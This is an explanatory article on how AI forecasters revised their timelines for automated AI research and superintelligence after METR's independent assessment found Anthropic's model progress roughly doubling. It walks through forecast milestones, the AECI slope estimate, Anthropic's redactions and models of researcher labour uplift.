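# How forecasters moved superintelligence predictions towards 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic

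## The milestones being forecast, and what forecasters expected before November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its technology about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the current acceleration. The Associated Press reported the estimate the same day in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), published by Scripps News. By 10 November the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, had updated its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, which not even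 the most bullish of them had thought likely in August.

### Reading a timeline

Forecasters call a prediction of this kind a timeline. It assigns probabilities to a range of future dates, but the public usually hears only one of those dates. Often it is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone. Sometimes it is the modal year, the single most likely one. For example, if a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over the decades after that, her modal year is 2027 but her median is in the middle of 2029.

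AI timeline forecasts tend to be skewed, with much of the probability concentrated in a few early years and the rest spread over a long tail. In August 2026, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The gap between his 50% and 90% dates is about four decades, compared with about two and a half years between his 10% and 50% dates.

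In January 2026 The Guardian and several other newspapers overlooked this difference when they reported that a leading AI expert had pushed back his date for catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the articles compared the group's old most likely year with a new figure of a different type, the date its model produces when every parameter is set to its median value. That date can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulations. The new figure also used Lifland's parameters, but the articles presented it as the view of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Both men adjust the model's output for factors it leaves out, and the group calls the result an "all-things-considered" forecast.

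Since August 2026, these forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. The AI Futures Project concedes that its members had not thought this question through before then, and that some of their assumptions differed from what the group's documents implied. The change affects comparisons between forecasts from 2025 and late 2026. If anything, it makes the later ones put the milestones slightly sooner than they would have under the old assumptions.

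### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped forecasting "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) because people define it in too many ways. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of how AI automates AI research and how fast AI then progresses, uses narrower milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so capable that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

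Besides coding, AI research requires what the group calls research taste, the skill of deciding which ideas to pursue, choosing which experiments to run with scarce computing power and working out what the results mean. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does all the coding and matches the best human researcher in taste. Lifland and colleagues describe this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Every SAR is by definition also an AC, so a consistent forecast cannot put SAR before AC.

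Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, including fields a SAR need not be any good at, such as law and accounting. In the model's working test, such a system exists in the present day and has the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It counts as TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do all of these jobs at once, since there might not be enough chips to run that many copies.

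Superintelligence, a higher milestone, usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers don't define it more precisely, but the AI Futures Project requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be at least twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scores 0 on a skill scale and the best human scores 3, superintelligence begins at 9.

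AI might progress from one milestone to the next through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. If progress keeps accelerating this way after AI has taken over AI research, all the way to superintelligence, forecasters call it an intelligence explosion. In some runs of the December 2025 model, AI went from SAR to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration died out, and AI reached superintelligence only after more computing power became available.

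"Superintelligence in 2027" is ambiguous. The AI Futures Project's November post is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but it mainly forecasts SAR, the point at which an explosion would start. Other people might mean TED-AI, or superintelligence in the strict sense. For any of these milestones, 2027 might be the median, the most likely year, or a year with a 20% chance that seems too large to ignore.

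Forecasters of these milestones need some measure of existing AI to extrapolate from. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number with arbitrary units. Around the end of 2025 the top score was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project assumed in its forecasting model that the current level was 161 and rising by 15 points a year.

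In that model the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, a quantity that counts both the computing power that goes into training and improvements in the software. A tenfold increase in training compute is therefore worth the same number of points whatever the starting level. A developer that doubles its pace on such a scale gains in six months what used to take a year. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, this is the measure behind the public part of METR's finding. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

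### AI 2027 and three revisions

The year 2027 became associated with these forecasts through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative scenario that begins with clumsy AI agents in mid-2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Coding automation comes in early 2026 and superhuman AI in 2027, after which the scenario splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-author Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

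The title of AI 2027 gave its authors' most likely year, but their medians were later. For AGI, which the group now equates with TED-AI, Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, and it moved to 2028 while the team was finishing the text. He says they considered moving the whole story back a year but decided against it because the rewriting would have taken a long time and changed little of substance. Both men's medians had once been much later. Kokotajlo's answers on a forecasting site in 2018 imply a median of around 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060.

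Their forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Events had run somewhat behind the scenario, but the group says that rebuilding its model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. With Lifland's parameters, one version of the old model predicted automated coding in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes roughly one year of that five-year difference to new parameter estimates, one to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, one to the inclusion of experiment compute (the computing power that researchers need to test ideas), and two to a smaller role for AI in speeding up AI research before coding is fully automated.

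Those two years concern the same quantity that METR set out to measure. The old model assumed that a constant doubling of research productivity would double the growth of software efficiency forever. The new model accounts for each improvement being harder to find than the last. It also corrects an error in how the old model filled in the years between the AI of the day and an automated coder, and it assumes less help from AI in those years than the correction alone required. The group had reasons for each change, but by the end of 2025 it had become noticeably more sceptical that AI would speed up AI research early on.

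In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the trend, bringing Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also came forward by about a year and a half. The main evidence was METR's time horizon, which tracks how long the coding tasks that AI can complete would take people. Both men had assumed that the time horizon doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full automation from three years to one.

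The August 2026 update changed less. Its authors described their timelines as slightly shorter and their methods as better. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. The medians for automated coding over the whole period were these:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (for a slightly stronger milestone, the "superhuman coder") | 2028 | 2030 | none yet |
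| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none yet |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none yet |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August figures used a new method, which extrapolates from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the level at full automation at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. In the full model, the doubling time also shrinks as AI automates more of the work. Kokotajlo's overall median, which combines this method with time horizons and company revenue, was six months earlier than the date from the simple calculation.

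The weak point is the uplift estimate of 2, which Kokotajlo chose as a number between METR's figures and those from Anthropic's staff. A METR study had found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat reassuring, but the same people had guessed the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project admits that it may have unconsciously favoured the views it already held.

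It also compared *AI 2027* with actual events and found that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the scenario's predictions were clearly wrong, including that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029, a little over a year after his median for automated coding. Lifland's and Halstead's medians for SAR were in 2029 at the earliest, because they cannot have been earlier than their dates for coding. In August, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more.

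### What was already public about the speed-up

Like the AI Futures Project, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was cautious. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly rely on his estimates. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt had also privately estimated that AI multiplied the labour of AI researchers by 1.7. The two numbers are compatible because, when computing power stays scarce, multiplying labour speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor.

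Anthropic's own statements suggested higher estimates, though outsiders had some reason to discount them. The company published a risk report on automated research in February 2026, and METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a staff survey in the report too small and too loosely framed to show much about the level of risk, and said the argument neglected the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research.

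In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company had passed 2 overall. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

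In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow their work. According to Brinsa, his first concern was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. Late that month the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. That was already above the top of Greenblatt's range for the year.

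Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed an S-1, which American regulators require beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as presenting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Cotra writes that, in the week of METR's report, Anthropic stated in the S-1 that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of its own models. The threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing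 power or other inputs, must also plausibly explain the doubling.

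## What METR measured at Anthropic

METR tried to measure such a speed-up from inside the company. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. METR says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it also reviewed metrics on pretraining (a model's initial training on huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (later training by trial and reward), Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model.

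METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and Anthropic could decline requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also notes METR's admission that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

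Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers go faster.

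### Reading a pace off AECI

The main evidence that remained public is a chart of AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model is a point on the chart, with its date on one axis and its score on the other. To read a pace off such a chart, an analyst fits a straight line to the models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the models since then. The slope of each line is a number of points per year, and the acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one:

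acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) ÷ (points per year before)

The units of the index are arbitrary, but they cancel out in the division. A straight line is a sensible default because the index rises by equal steps when effective compute grows by equal percentages. If Anthropic had kept its old rate of growth, the later models would lie on a continuation of the first line, however good they were. A steeper line means the rate has risen.

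METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the same figures.

At that pace, one year brings as much progress as nearly two years did before (12 × 1.9 = 22.8 months). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, which is the growth rate the AI Futures Project had assumed for the public index in August. The two indices may not be on exactly the same scale, but if they are close, the August forecasts assumed a current pace similar to Anthropic's old one.

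The other estimates translate in the same way:

| Estimate | Acceleration | Months of earlier progress in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result under other analysis choices | 1.1 | 13 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Lower end of the confidence interval | 1.5 | 18 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| Upper end of the confidence interval | 2.8 | 34 |
| Highest result under other analysis choices | 2.9 | 35 |

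The Associated Press reported in a story on Scripps News that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is roughly right, but METR's baseline was an average over about a year and a half, ending roughly a year before the report appeared.

### How much the result depends on the method

This kind of confidence interval accounts for the scatter of the points around the lines, but not for the possibility that the analyst should have drawn the lines differently. When METR varied its method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so at the low end the choice of method matters more than the noise in the data. All of these results are above 1, which means each has Anthropic speeding up. But an acceleration of 1.1 would add only about five weeks of progress a year, which hardly anyone would notice.

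The alternative estimate hardest to reconcile with 1.9 includes models from all developers and is only 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's figures for the earlier period may be too low, in which case its old pace was faster than it looks and 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores a better guide to real ability and give the Anthropic-only estimate more weight. Pooling would also lower the result if other companies had not sped up as much, and then the two estimates would not conflict. The public data do not settle which explanation is right.

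EconoTimes lists Anthropic's comparatively slow historical growth, which served as the baseline, among the factors that could have raised METR's estimate. A company that starts slowly can double its pace by catching up with the rest of the industry, and such a doubling is weaker evidence of how fast the frontier will move next.

On the other hand, AI progress in general seems to have sped up during METR's baseline period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models first appeared in late 2024, in the middle of the baseline period. For the industry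 as a whole, then, the pace METR used for comparison already includes some of the gain from reasoning models, and a further acceleration needs another explanation.

METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models are approaching the maximum score and better ones have little room to show their advantage. Saturation would normally make progress look slower than it is. But it also leaves the index relying on fewer, harder tests, so any tuning of the models to those tests distorts the index more. METR lists such overfitting among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate.

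### Why the unreleased models matter

AI companies use some models internally that they have not released, so a chart of public models is always somewhat behind. METR's chart includes several unreleased models under names such as "Model 2" and "Model 4". Mowshowitz reports that including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

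More importantly, they help distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a family of models above Opus, its previous top family. Mowshowitz concedes that, going by public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-off step and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

A one-time jump and a lasting increase in pace lead to very different extrapolations. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and Mythos added 14 points all at once. The gain that year would be 29 points, almost twice the old pace, but the following year would bring only 15. If the pace itself had doubled, the following year would bring about 30. An analyst needs models from after the jump to tell the two cases apart, and several of those were still inside Anthropic.

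Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single jump as the whole explanation. The commenter dprkay, who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways, agrees but thinks a jump was probably part of it. In dprkay's version, a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the pre-Mythos trend fits the data quite well. Any speed-up from using Mythos should take a while to show, since training takes time and researchers have to learn what a new model is good for. When dprkay starts the steeper line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, its slope is 1.69 times that of the pre-Mythos trend.

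In another of these charts, which excludes Mythos, the remaining models are mostly Opus models and have recently gained about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. This cannot last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. A plausible explanation is that Anthropic trains the newer Opus models partly on Mythos's output, a technique called distillation, which lets them catch up. The part of the recent rise that comes from catching up would then be temporary. dprkay guesses from all this that the pace is now about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

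These are informal exercises on a small number of points, and dprkay admits that the pattern could be noise. Some of the charts also depend on guesses about which family an unreleased model belongs to. METR later identified one such model, the point called "Model 3 Early", as a version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) had tested that version before its release and recorded its observations on 23 September. It found the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The main evidence was the model's strong performance on a test called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with information from Anthropic. This gives at least one of the unreleased points some support from outside the index, although part of that support came from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

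### From a slope to a judgment

Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They had seen evidence besides AECI that they could not publish, so their estimate is not just 1.9 rounded up. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would make less than four extra months of progress in a year, and at 3 times, it would make two extra years of progress.

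Both the index and the overall estimate concern well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. METR is unsure how closely progress on these tasks tracks ability in messier work. This matters for forecasts of automated research, because research requires judgments that are hard to benchmark, such as which idea is worth a month of experiments. A doubled pace of progress on AECI could accompany a smaller improvement in research taste, or conceivably a larger one.

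METR is most confident, among its findings on the causes, that faster growth in training compute did not produce the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more and more computing power to train its models during the baseline period, and continued growth at the same rate would have kept the slope the same. If that growth did not speed up, the extra progress must have come from better methods, better data or other improvements in how Anthropic uses its computing power.

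It is less clear what this finding implies about a jump. At first dprkay took it as METR's reason for not including one, then wondered whether METR meant only that the change in slope had some other cause. As one explanation, dprkay suggests that the preview version of Mythos was on the same training-compute trend as Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were substantially below it. Mythos would then look like a leap compared with Opus 4.7 even though the compute trend had not changed. METR's published wording is consistent with this explanation.

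Training compute is also different from the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after accounting for growth in this research compute.

METR's own guess is that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2, so Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR had no decisive evidence for the split, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. (METR gave little weight to informal staff polls in which some answers were as high as 12 times.)

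The 80% applies to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, when the steeper part of the chart begins. The 1.9 is a slope over that entire steeper period, so multiplying it by 80% doesn't give AI's contribution. If AI's share has been growing, the latest months are more informative about it than the average, but they include too few models for a reliable slope.

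Little is public about the other factors. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

Even on METR's estimate, Anthropic's models mostly speed up research by helping people. They could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on their own. But researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested to them such contributions could come soon.

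METR also looked for anything likely to stop the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for forecasters, because it concerns the future, while the AECI slope only describes the past. It is also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz complains. Readers cannot tell which ones METR considered or how close any came to being a problem.

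The same is true to varying degrees of the other judgments. Readers can redraw the lines on the AECI chart, as dprkay did, but they cannot see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help to test both the overall figure of 2 and the finding on training compute. The report gives no separate figures for how much each stage of model training has sped up, or for AI's part in each stage, so readers cannot break the 80% down into its components. It also omits Anthropic's forecasts for its future models, which bear on whether the acceleration will continue.

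Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Publishing everything would let outsiders join the discussion, but might not settle how to interpret the evidence.

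Cotra thinks METR's public conclusions are enough to say that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's central estimate is right at the required doubling, but its uncertainty extends well to both sides, so the pace could easily still be less than double. The requirement about causes is easier to meet because AI only has to be a plausible cause, which METR's 80% figure matches.

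### The review of Anthropic's August risk report

METR also used its access to review Anthropic's public August report on the risks of automated research. In that report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. The company had become less confident that the speed-up was still below a factor of 2, because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. From figures in the report's private version, METR worked out that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold speed-up. As Brinsa reports, METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's later estimate compared it with an earlier period.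 On the simple split above, if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, Anthropic is moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 ÷ 1.2).

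## What a doubled pace implies about how much AI speeds up researchers

Researchers' work is only one of the things that make Anthropic's models better. If the others keep growing at their old rates, AI has to multiply that work by much more than two to double the pace of progress. In the post she published the day after METR's report, Cotra estimated that this multiplier, called the labour uplift, would have to be around 10.

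Forecasters care about this number because it suggests how close AI is to doing the research without people. Greenblatt wrote in April that believing in an uplift of even 4 would move his median forecast for an Automated Coder from about four years away to about 1.3 years (*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research). The forecast would move mostly because he would conclude that existing AI was further along than he had realised. His best guess for the uplift at the time was 1.55.

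### How much faster the software has to improve

Cotra starts with the two sources of growth in capability, training compute and what Anthropic sometimes calls compute multipliers. These multipliers are improvements to algorithms and architectures that give the same capability for less training compute. A multiplier of 2 lets a company train an equally good model with half the compute. Effective compute is training compute times all the accumulated multipliers, and it is convenient to count in doublings.

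Suppose that before the acceleration training compute doubled twice a year and so did the multipliers, for four doublings of effective compute in all. Twice that pace means eight doublings a year. If training compute stays on its old trend, as METR believes it did, it still provides two of them. The multipliers have to provide the other six, three times as many as before. If software had instead provided four doublings out of six, it would now have to provide ten out of twelve, which is 2.5 times as many. The general rule is

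software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ software's share of earlier growth

Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 this way. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Software's share of AI progress is not well known either. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes existing estimates of software progress as incredibly uncertain because they depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions. Relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Software progress would have to speed up fourfold to double the overall pace if its share were a third, and 2.25-fold if its share were 80%.

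Epoch AI also says much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that work better at larger scale. If so, the gains from innovations and from training compute are hard to separate, because adding compute also makes those innovations more effective.

### From faster software to faster researchers

To find compute multipliers, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so each gets a power of one half:

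speed of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

Each quantity here is a multiple of its old-trend value. If experiment compute has stayed on trend, its value is 1, and the labour uplift must be the square of the software speed-up. Doubling software progress therefore requires a labour uplift of 4, and tripling it requires 9.

Cotra's third step moves her estimate from this range to about 10. Each compute multiplier is harder to find than the last. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more researchers and buying more computing power. At a faster pace, multipliers get harder to find more quickly, but hiring continues at roughly the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

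To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose that ideas become 50% harder to find in a normal year, and that growth in staff and computing power exactly makes up for it. If software progress then speeds up 2.5-fold, the uplift must initially be 6.25. After six months, the company has made fifteen months of progress, and ideas are 1.66 times as hard to find. Normal growth has made up for only a factor of 1.22, so research effort is too small by a factor of 1.36. Because research effort depends on the square root of labour, the uplift has to rise by the square of 1.36, to about 11.5. Cotra does not give this calculation, and she describes her own estimate of 10 as very uncertain, with substantially more or less also plausible.

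Greenblatt's model, which he published seven months earlier, has the same structure with slightly different numbers. Labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, and software accounts for two thirds of overall progress. An uplift of 4 makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast (4 to the power of 0.55). The other third of progress comes from training compute and doesn't speed up, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of about 5.3. This figure leaves out diminishing returns, so it is comparable to Cotra's range of 4 to 9, not her 10.

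The powers are partly guesswork. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. Doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of 3.7 with the first pair and 21 with the second. Greenblatt believed the AI Futures Model would require about 8.

Anthropic's own estimate was far higher. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an uplift of 4 and wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical because he thought an uplift of 40 would far more than double the pace. By October the pace had roughly doubled, by METR's estimate, yet even the highest uplift figures from Anthropic's staff were far below 40.

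A Cobb-Douglas function also builds in an assumption about how well researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats it as the middle case of a more general formula, with a parameter called the elasticity of substitution. At 1, the formula is Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, labour and compute are complements, and having more of one is of limited use without more of the other. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, for example, the formula becomes

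speed of software progress = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays at 1, the result can never exceed 2, however fast the researchers become, because they run out of computing power to test their ideas. Overall progress could then speed up by at most 1.5 to 1.7 times. On this view, either METR's estimate is too high or Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before. Greenblatt thinks research is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

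### What it means to be ten times faster

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, thinking, reading, talking and typing ten times faster. She warns against picturing it as ten researchers in place of each one, because ten people working together achieve less than ten times what one could alone. They have to coordinate, and some steps have to wait for others. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

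Greenblatt calls this quantity serial labour acceleration and defines it by a choice. Suppose a company could keep its AI, or give it up and have all its staff work X times as fast at everything, including meetings. The uplift is the X at which the company would not mind either way. He contrasts this with several other things that people might mean by the same number:

- **Extra staff:** how many times larger the company would have to be, without AI, to get as much done.
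- **The same work without AI:** how much longer last week's work would have taken.
- **AI's share of the work:** for example, the proportion of code that AI writes.

All three tend to give more impressive figures for the same real benefit. People with AI take on jobs they would never have done by hand, so asking how long last week's work would have taken without it overstates what the company gained. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more. The extra experiments are worth something, but if people used to skip the least promising ideas, the extra experiments are worth less on average than those researchers would have run anyway.

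By August, AI agents that Anthropic's staff were using interactively worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). But someone has to direct the agents and check their output, and human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The uplift could therefore be well below 6.

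Lines of code can also overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that code per engineer per day increased eightfold in the second quarter of 2026, but said the true gain in productivity was almost certainly smaller.

### The emoji polls

Cotra noticed that her figure of 10 agreed surprisingly well with estimates from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji reactions to indicate how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. By October the average answer was about 12.

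METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. An emoji poll does not prompt people to think through a choice like Greenblatt's, and a person's own work in a given week is only part of research. Colleagues can also see each other's reactions on Slack, so one person's answer can influence the next. In its May review of Anthropic's earlier staff survey, METR had already cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

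Greenblatt had similar complaints about the survey behind the figure of 4 in April. Anthropic had published almost nothing about what it asked or how long people spent answering. He thought reasonably informed employees who had considered the matter in detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5. He would rather have a survey of people who understand the different definitions than an unbiased sample of the staff.

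The agreement with Cotra's estimate is also less impressive than it looks, because her estimate is loose enough that a poll result of 6 or 20 would have been compatible with it too. With an uplift of 12, Greenblatt's formula gives an overall pace almost 3 times the old one, the top of the range that METR would not have found surprising, and only diminishing returns bring it back down towards 2.

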